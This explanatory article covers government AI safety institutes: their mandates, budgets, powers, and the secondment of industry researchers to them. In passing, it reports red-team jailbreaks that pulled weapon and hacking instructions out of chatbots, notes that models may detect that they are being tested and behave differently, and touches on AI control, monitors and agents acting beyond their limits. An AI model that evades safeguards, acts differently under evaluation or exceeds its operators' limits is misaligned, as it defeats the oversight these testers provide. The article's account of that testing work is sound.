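# Government AI safety institutes and the secondment of industry researchers to them

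## What government AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. One of the largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In spring 2026 The New York Times described four of its specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but after the specialists used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step method. The same team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After such tests, the team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute has no power to require a fix or to keep a model off the market.

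Testing is the main part of an institute's work, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries on what new models can do, and it researches remedies, partly through more than £15 million in grants to outside teams. Its American counterpart is a much smaller centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 that centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which is known as pre-deployment testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Institutes sometimes advise the head of government directly. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did so as AISI's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the Prime Minister's office published on 30 November.

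Government AI safety institutes mostly lack power over AI companies. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank brief on the British, American and Japanese institutes, lists the absence of regulatory powers as one of their defining features. The main exception is the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. Elsewhere, institutes see models before release because developers have agreed to give them access.

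The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute also runs tests, but it publishes only part of what it learns, and its guidance is not binding. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the access is partial and the companies decide how far it goes.

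### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the people who knew most about the dangers of advanced AI worked for the companies that sold it. AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street that year between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that they told him the pace of development had surprised even them, a claim that none of his staff could check.

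Relying on developers' own tests is a problem mostly because of the developers' incentives. As Sunak put it, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model faces a delay, extra spending on safeguards (the measures that stop users from obtaining harmful help) or a less useful product. The same developer picks the tests, decides how thorough they are and chooses what to publish. The findings can be too optimistic even if nobody lies, because testers may stop looking once they see reassuring results. Developers also have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would hurt them badly, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product.

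*AI Safety Institutes* adds two considerations that would apply even if every developer were scrupulous. First, developers share no standard for the quality and consistency of their tests, so a reassuring result from one company may not mean the same as one from another. Second, some tests, such as those for biological and chemical weapons, involve sensitive national security information that only authorised government staff may handle. A company can measure whether its model answers a question about these weapons, but it may not be allowed to know whether the answer would work.

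None of this quite shows that the tester must be a government. Outsiders often find holes in AI products, and academics in Italy recently got bomb-related instructions out of a model by writing their requests as poetry. But academics usually test products that are already on sale. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement. A university group with an ordinary subscription could not have done that work. The case for government testers therefore rests more on early access, secret knowledge and having no product to sell than on greater skill.

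The New York Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, even though both companies have their own safety teams. This is good evidence that company testing misses problems, and some evidence that government testing is worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because AISI's specialists work for hours with custom software, unlike a typical criminal, and breaking a safeguard falls far short of carrying out an attack.

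IAPS collects several objections to the institutes. Some critics think they are too specialised, at the expense of bias and fairness or of national competitiveness. Others think they duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. The most fundamental objection concerns their closeness to industry, which IAPS calls productive but a possible threat to impartiality. An institute would probably struggle to avoid this closeness altogether. Ian Hogarth's third progress report as AISI's chair, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave the institute's core performance measure as its staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The total had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. Much of that experience comes from the companies whose systems are being tested.

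### From taskforce to institute, and the changes of name

The British body began around mid-2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its early purpose was partly to prove that civil servants could do this sort of work at all. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and the Taskforce opened it with demonstrations of what AI systems could do. Hogarth counts 28 signatories to the resulting Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the EU. Nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Sunak also made the Taskforce a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and had started pre-deployment testing.

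The United States announced an institute in the same month as the summit, under an executive order by President Biden. Japan, Canada and Singapore followed in 2024, and in May of that year ten countries and the EU set up an international network. The New York Times's list of countries with similar bodies in 2026 also includes Australia, China, France and India. These bodies vary a good deal, and having one does not prove that a country can test a frontier model.

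The word "safety" then began to disappear from the institutes' names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

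The extent of the change is disputed, but the renaming narrowed the institute's remit less than the headlines suggested. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* presents it as a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to square with his own report of a year earlier, which made the effects of AI on individuals and society a separate strand of testing. Catastrophic risk did stay within the remit, though. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), included dangers "from the models themselves" among the institute's concerns, alongside malicious use. AISI also still lists the influence of AI on people's views as a research area.

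The American institute has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's primary role appeared "more or less the same". In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, news reports, including CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

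The newest name is easy to misunderstand because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Trump's order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre's current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, also matches the June 2025 version in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's operations have changed more than its mandate. By November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

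### What the tests are about

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive, even though it remains just as dangerous. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent can try to break into a computer network, while a chatbot can only tell a person how to do it.

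*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm from weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of human control over AI. Institutes also work on lesser harms. AISI, for example, has studied whether chatbots can sway people's political opinions, and it works on fraud, which is a serious crime but not usually a catastrophe. Of the catastrophic risks, loss of control is the least settled part of official mandates. The US centre's task list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it will concentrate on, but does not explicitly include an AI system escaping its operators' control.

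The centre's work has nonetheless covered the subject. On 16 October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their central definition. An "SI control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits. The computer system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and the attacker as the cause. If the agent departs from its task without being prompted, that is a failure of control. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried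 an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work.

The most familiar tests measure ability. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Other tests examine a model's tendencies when it has some freedom in how it acts, including whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. A particular weakness of these tests is that the model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility that AISI researchers study in its own right. In the session on Parliament Square, the specialists tested safeguards by checking whether a determined attacker could get past the chatbot's refusals.

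An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Testers cannot tell how much information a chatbot could give about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss the subject, which is why developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Strong safeguards against malicious users also offer little protection against an agent that causes harm unprompted, because there is no malicious request to block. A statement that a model "passed its safety tests" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these questions the tests were designed to answer.

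### Secondees, alumni hires and other outside experts

Institutes need people who have built frontier models or found ways to break them, and they bring such people in from outside government in several ways. In a *secondment*, a person (the *secondee*) works for a host body for a limited time while remaining employed by their home organisation. An *alumni hire* has left a developer and joined the institute's own staff. A consultant sells the institute a defined piece of work, and an academic placement brings in a university researcher for a period. These are the usual terms, but contracts vary and the legal routes differ between countries.

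| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where the person goes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The home organisation, sometimes with a refund from the institute | The institute | Back to the home organisation |
| Alumni hire | The institute | The institute | Anywhere; no old job is waiting |
| Consultancy | The institute, through a fee | The consultant, within the contract | On to other clients |
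| Academic placement | The university, the institute or both | The institute, sometimes jointly with the university | Back to the university |

AISI's best-known recruits from industry are former employees of AI companies rather than secondees. Jade Leung came from OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her current role in September. Geoffrey Irving led a safety team at Google DeepMind before he joined AISI as a research director. The academic pattern is a temporary stay, as with David Krueger, an assistant professor who spent six months helping to set up the institute and then returned to university work and advocacy. AISI also used outside organisations to build some of its tests. By February 2024 it had turned to more than 20, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse.

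Many of the people who do what some call a government "tour of duty" at AISI gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. They are alumni hires rather than secondees, even if they soon return to industry. A secondee from a developer would remain employed by the company throughout, and could spend the posting testing a model made by that company or its closest rival.

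## Choosing the institute's mandate, powers and place in government

A government that founds an AI safety institute has to decide which department will host it, whether to establish it by law or by a minister's decision, and whether it will advise or regulate. It also has to decide which risks the institute will cover, how large its budget will be and who its head will report to. Britain and the United States made most of these choices quickly in 2023, and both have since revised them.

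### Where the institute sits

AISI began inside a ministry. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which put it in the ordinary chain of command under the technology secretary. Andy Burnham abolished that department on becoming Prime Minister in July 2026, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took over the job of spreading AI through the civil service, so AISI now shares a department with people who have a reason to hope that its tests go well.

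The US centre sits inside NIST, which mainly writes technical standards that companies follow voluntarily. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the centre received in June 2025, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and checking foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. A standards agency suits people who want to develop test methods that everyone can reuse, but it is less suitable for people who need to warn the president, because the centre's head answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary.

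The EU AI Office is part of the EU's executive and gets its powers from the AI Act. Japan's institute sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software skills and cybersecurity. The institute coordinates several ministries that keep their own responsibilities for AI, and it publishes guides on how to evaluate models. This arrangement avoids a dispute over which ministry should be in charge of AI, but it leaves the institute with little authority of its own.

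### Money and staff

AISI's funding is easy to misread because press reports mix multi-year totals with annual figures. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the British government had backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), and compared this with the roughly $10 million the US centre would receive that year. The British figure covers several years, so the comparison overstates the gap about fivefold.

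AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. That is not an ideal source for a budget, but the figure is consistent with others. In its 2025 spending review, the UK government allocated £240 million to AISI, which is £60–80 million a year if spread over three or four years. The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which is also roughly consistent.

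The gap will probably widen. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, without saying how many years it covers. This money is not part of the £360 million, because it was announced after the May report. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, lists the same sum among the final Budget measures. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission, so at least some of the industry that AISI examines wants it to be larger.

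The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the work would cost. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told him in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

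Staff numbers are harder to compare. The New York Times reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees, while Mint, four months later, reported more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press called the US centre "tiny" without giving a headcount. The Commission counted more than 125 staff at the EU AI Office in 2025, but that includes lawyers, economists and administrators, since a regulator needs people who can defend its decisions in court. These figures are therefore not evidence that the EU has more people testing models than Britain does.

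| | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in government** | Cabinet Office; a directorate of the technology ministry until July 2026 | NIST, within the Commerce Department | European Commission | Information-technology Promotion Agency, working across ministries |
| **Basis** | Ministerial decision | Executive decision; a bill would put it in law | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Government decision |
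| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny" (Associated Press) | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | A few dozen in 2025 |
| **Annual money** | About £66 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of the host agency's budget |
| **Powers over developers** | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and fine | None |
| **Duty to publish** | None in law; publishes research by choice | None in law; public reports stopped in 2026 | Must list models with systemic risk, but has no general duty to publish test results | None in law; publishes guidance |

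### How many risks to cover

When Sunak launched AISI, he wanted it to explore every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The 2025 decision to drop bias and free speech from AISI's remit drew criticism from people who had expected it to deal with both. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed and that it was unclear who would handle them if AISI did not.

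Birtwistle's second point is more serious. An institute with about 100 specialists can reasonably concentrate on biological weapons and cyber-attacks, where few others have the skills or the security clearance. Biased hiring software or a faulty medical tool calls for different expertise, and the regulators of employment and medicine already know those fields. But the argument for a narrow mandate holds only if those regulators take on the risks the institute leaves out. If they don't, the government will be neglecting those risks while appearing to have focused its work.

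The American mandate creates a different problem, a conflict of interest. When Lutnick renamed the centre, he said that it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation". An office with both tasks has a reason to judge American products more gently than foreign ones. NDTV reported that by July 2026 the centre had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. There are good security reasons to examine these models, and an assessment can be accurate whatever its motive, but readers would find the results easier to trust if the centre did not also have a commercial goal.

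### Advising or regulating

AISI and the US centre depend on voluntary access agreements, while the EU AI Office can enforce the AI Act. The act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that the models' abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

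To enforce the rules, the office can first demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface and, if necessary, to the source code. When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

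The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the act's rules on these models, and also for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. The last two grounds matter most for testing, because a developer that refuses the EU AI Office access risks a large fine, whereas one that refuses AISI loses some goodwill.

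The powers are too new to show whether a regulator learns more about models than an adviser does. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it makes formal demands, and it must hear the developer's side before it imposes a fine. A penalty or a withdrawal would come at the end of that process, which the office has been able to begin only since August 2026. For now, the office influences developers mostly through the possibility that it will use its powers.

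A regulator may also learn less than an adviser in some respects. Engineers can show an adviser an embarrassing flaw and ask for help fixing it. They will be more careful with an office that can fine their company for the flaw, and their lawyers will probably want to review what they disclose. The AI Act also mainly covers models that a developer places on the EU market. If a company uses a dangerous model only internally in California, the Commission has much less authority to examine it, whereas a voluntary agreement can cover any model the developer is willing to show.

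British ministers have promised more AI regulation than they have enacted. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Another law, passed in 2026, lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, with an emphasis on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by October. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark did not mention AISI in her answer and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

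Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, sounded firmer in an October 2026 speech, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, correctly on the evidence so far, that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### The US centre in 2026

The US centre shows what can happen to an institute that has no law of its own to protect it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term, left after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his exit was confirmed on 20 July. The administration did not explain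 his departure. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees the centre, took over as interim director, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

The centre was also losing influence within the government. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the listed participants included the Commerce Department and Homeland Security but not the centre. The omission is striking, since one of the centre's main jobs is to find out how well AI models can exploit such flaws. But it is fairly weak evidence of a deliberate snub, because the centre could still contribute through the Commerce Department.

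Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes an earlier and clearer sign of rivalry, a struggle over who should assess new models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and believed that a new executive order gave another group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. In the same period, the White House told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments and to take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. A White House memo on national security discussed AI threats without mentioning the centre.

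In October CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

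On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This sourcing is weak on its own, but The Information gave a similar account, citing a serving White House official. The reports differ in detail, and neither establishes who now approves the centre's work.

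Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects to the growing tendency to treat model safety as a national security matter. He argues that this favours secrecy and executive discretion, and draws attention away from the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the move answer that an institute close to the president would be more prominent and perhaps get more money.

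The supporters have a better case than it may seem. The centre was already being left out while it was still firmly part of the Commerce Department, as Gold Eagle and the national security memo show. Formal distance from the White House did not protect it, since the White House could still dismiss its director and stop its reports. If the president's staff have that power anyway, the centre may as well attend their meetings.

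But the supporters' prediction about money has yet to come true, because the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. And an informal reporting line is a bad way to bring an institute closer to power, because the Commerce Department and the White House can each say the other is responsible for a missing report. With a formal line, Congress would know whom to question. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but now that the reports are no longer public, outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did.

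### An independent body or a team close to ministers

None of the four bodies in the table is independent of the government that funds it. The EU AI Office has a basis in law, but it is part of the Commission, which also makes industrial policy and negotiates trade deals with the United States. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a law firm's summary of the spending review, reported in June 2025 that AISI would become an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Thirteen months later, the government moved it to the Cabinet Office instead.

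A statutory, independent institute could have a head whom ministers cannot dismiss without cause, a protected budget and a duty to publish its findings. Each of these protections would have made a difference in Washington in 2026. But the law has to spell them out, and they are the provisions a government is least keen to write. If Congress merely gave the US centre a legal existence and $20 million a year, the president's staff could still choose its leaders and hold back its reports.

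Britain shows the risk of relying on goodwill instead. AISI has no more legal protection than the US centre, and has done well because successive prime ministers valued it. The 2026 reorganisation moved it to a new department, and such changes are expensive and disruptive even when ministers mean well. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million at the start and much more in lost productivity. Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that random reorganisations drive civil servants out. That is a serious danger for AISI, whose main asset is a hundred or so people with other job offers.

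The case for keeping an institute close to ministers is that they offer speed and influence. Passing a law takes years, as Labour's unfulfilled promise shows, and a law written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots when the problem in 2026 was agents. A minister can change an institute's priorities much faster. Ministers can also take up an institute's problems with other governments, which an independent institute would need a minister to do. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the US government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

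AISI also has some influence through the people who lead it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute before he returned to lead it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He replaced an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who went back to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with such careers can get a warning heard quickly, but they may find it harder than an outsider would to publish something that embarrasses the government.

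Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would be independent of the White House but led by the industry, and Hassabis runs one of the companies it would oversee. This would solve the problem of political interference but bring back the industry self-regulation that governments founded the institutes to address.

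A compromise looks more promising than either extreme. A government could keep the testers inside a department, where they can get secret information and a minister's attention, and pass a short law to protect the few things ministers will be tempted to interfere with. The law could fix the head's term and require the institute to publish its results by a deadline, except for dangerous details. It could also require the institute to tell a parliamentary committee whenever someone outside the institute blocks a report. A hostile minister could still cut the institute's funding, but the cut would have to appear in a public budget.

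## Bringing in researchers from AI companies

Even with a secure budget and a clear mandate, an AI safety institute can do little without people who are able to test frontier models. Most of these people work for AI developers, which pay far more than governments do. An institute can hire them from developers, take them on secondment for a year or two, or train academics and recent graduates to do the testing.

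### Skills and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the developers look for similar people. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advert from July 2026, is for someone to protect the systems on which AISI runs its tests. AISI wanted a good programmer who thinks like an attacker, and was willing to teach the rest. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, an advert from November, is for someone to stop hackers from misusing the company's models. OpenAI wants candidates who know how to train large language models and have "significant experience" of building safeguards against abuse at scale. Few people can get experience of building such safeguards outside a large technology company, and an institute has no product with millions of users on which its staff could learn how safeguards fail.

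The shortage is worse in the United States. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the US centre lacks the technical staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

London allows the fairest comparison of pay because AISI and some developers both recruit there. In early 2026 Anthropic advertised a London post for a research engineer in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at £250,000 to £270,000 a year plus equity. AISI pays its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, so even those at its top level would earn at least £105,000 more at Anthropic, excluding equity. AISI's pension narrows the gap slightly. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, which comes to roughly £21,600 at the top level, where base salary is only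 about half of pay and the rest is a "technical allowance".

The pay gap is larger for people who train models than for people who study their safety. Built In's copy of an Anthropic advert from May 2026, *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, gives a salary range of £260,000 to £630,000. This is awkward for institutes because the people who train models know most about what developers don't tell outsiders.

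There is a similar pay gap at the top. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* lists a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 to run the whole institute. OpenAI offered $555,000 (about £415,000) plus equity for a Head of Preparedness to lead its testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*. Anthropic pays even beginners on its temporary research fellowships £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 over a full year, which is more than AISI pays at the third of its five levels.

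Developers can also raise pay faster than a government can. An earlier copy of the same advert, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), listed a range of $295,000 to $445,000 in February 2026. By November the range was $380,000 to $500,000, so the minimum had risen by 29% in nine months. This is only one post, and OpenAI may have decided that it wanted somebody more senior.

Some people take the lower salary anyway. The Indian Express reports that Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads AISI's red team (the specialists who attack models to find their weaknesses), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. AISI can also offer researchers access to unreleased models from several companies, whereas a developer can offer access only to its own.

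Security vetting shrinks the pool further. The July post required a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. For work on chemical and biological weapons, AISI requires the stricter Developed Vetting, and *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* sets a minimum of five years' UK residence in the last ten. AISI says it may be able to take people of any nationality, but a British citizen who has spent the past decade at a company in San Francisco would not meet this residence requirement. A secondee from the same company presumably wouldn't either, which matters because biological weapons are one of the subjects on which institutes most need outside help.

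### How quickly the knowledge ages

Expertise in frontier models goes out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester who knows the quirks of the best model one year may therefore find that the model is ordinary the next.

Developers' safety measures change quickly as well. Geoffrey Irving, the former Google DeepMind researcher who became AISI's chief scientist, gives an example in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave. When AISI began its research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its operators, no developer had such measures in place, so AISI's researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have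 introduced monitors that check what their models have been doing. Someone who left either company before that would have no first-hand experience of these monitors.

The performance measure that Hogarth reported in 2024 was AISI's combined years of frontier AI experience, which seems to count a year at OpenAI in 2020 the same as a year there in 2023. Detailed knowledge of how a company trains and protects its current models goes out of date, but some skills last, such as knowing how to design an experiment or when to distrust a surprisingly good result.

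The best argument for secondment is that secondees arrive with current knowledge and can be replaced before it goes out of date. But current knowledge is also what a developer most wants to keep secret. A secondee is still the developer's employee, with a duty of confidentiality, and may be unable to share what the institute hoped to learn.

### Which routes are open

Whether an institute can borrow a developer's employee depends on the country.

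| Route | Open to a developer's employee? | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long | What the person may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK:** inward secondment | Yes | The developer, usually with a refund from the institute | The institute | Up to two years in most cases | Whatever vetting and the institute's agreements with developers allow |
| **US:** Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | The home organisation, the agency or both | The agency | Two years, renewable for two more | Much the same as federal staff, subject to clearance |
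| **US:** special government employee | Yes | The agency or nobody; the developer may keep paying its own salary | The agency | 130 days in any 365 | Whatever clearance and conflict rules allow |
| **US:** cooperative research agreement | Yes | Each side pays its own people | Both sides, as agreed | The length of the project | Material for the joint project |
| **EU:** seconded national expert | Not in the ordinary way | The home employer, with an allowance from the Commission | The Commission | Six months to two years, normally renewable up to four | What the Commission assigns, under an official's supervision |
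| **Japan:** public–private exchange law | Yes, but for ministries | The government | The ministry | Up to three years, extendable to five | Not matters concerning the person's own company |

#### Britain

British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, allows ten exceptions, and secondment is the third. Civil Service guidance lets a department take a secondee for up to two years without a competition. Neither this guidance nor the definition of secondment in Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* excludes secondees from a company that the department is testing.

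The manager who wants the secondee starts the process. The Welsh Government (2026), whose policy follows the same recruitment principles, requires its managers to get approval, confirm that they can afford the salary and expenses, and check that the person is eligible. The department then negotiates an agreement with the company. The civil service guidance recommends involving personnel, finance and, if necessary, legal staff from the start, and including the secondee in the discussions. A Welsh manager who later wants to extend the secondment must submit a business case in good time.

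The Civil Service Commission must approve in advance any appointment by exception, such as a secondment, if it is at director level or above or if the salary reaches the minimum for directors, about £100,000 (Civil Service Commission, 2024). If the Commission counts the salary paid by a secondee's home employer, almost any researcher from a frontier developer would exceed this threshold. The Commission publishes its approvals every month, so such a secondment would probably appear in public records. Departments can approve other secondments themselves, and those are harder to find.

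Secondment is an expensive way to get staff. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme* recommends that secondees stay on their home organisation's payroll and that the host reimburse the cost. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) describes the same arrangement and adds that the host must pay VAT because it is buying a service. Departments generally can't reclaim VAT on secondees.

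Suppose AISI borrowed a researcher whom Anthropic pays £260,000. With VAT at 20%, the bill would be £312,000. An employee at AISI's top level costs about £167,000 including the pension contribution, so the secondee would cost nearly as much as two such employees. Anthropic could offer to pay the researcher itself. AISI would then get an expert almost for free, but Anthropic would be paying one of the people who judge its products.

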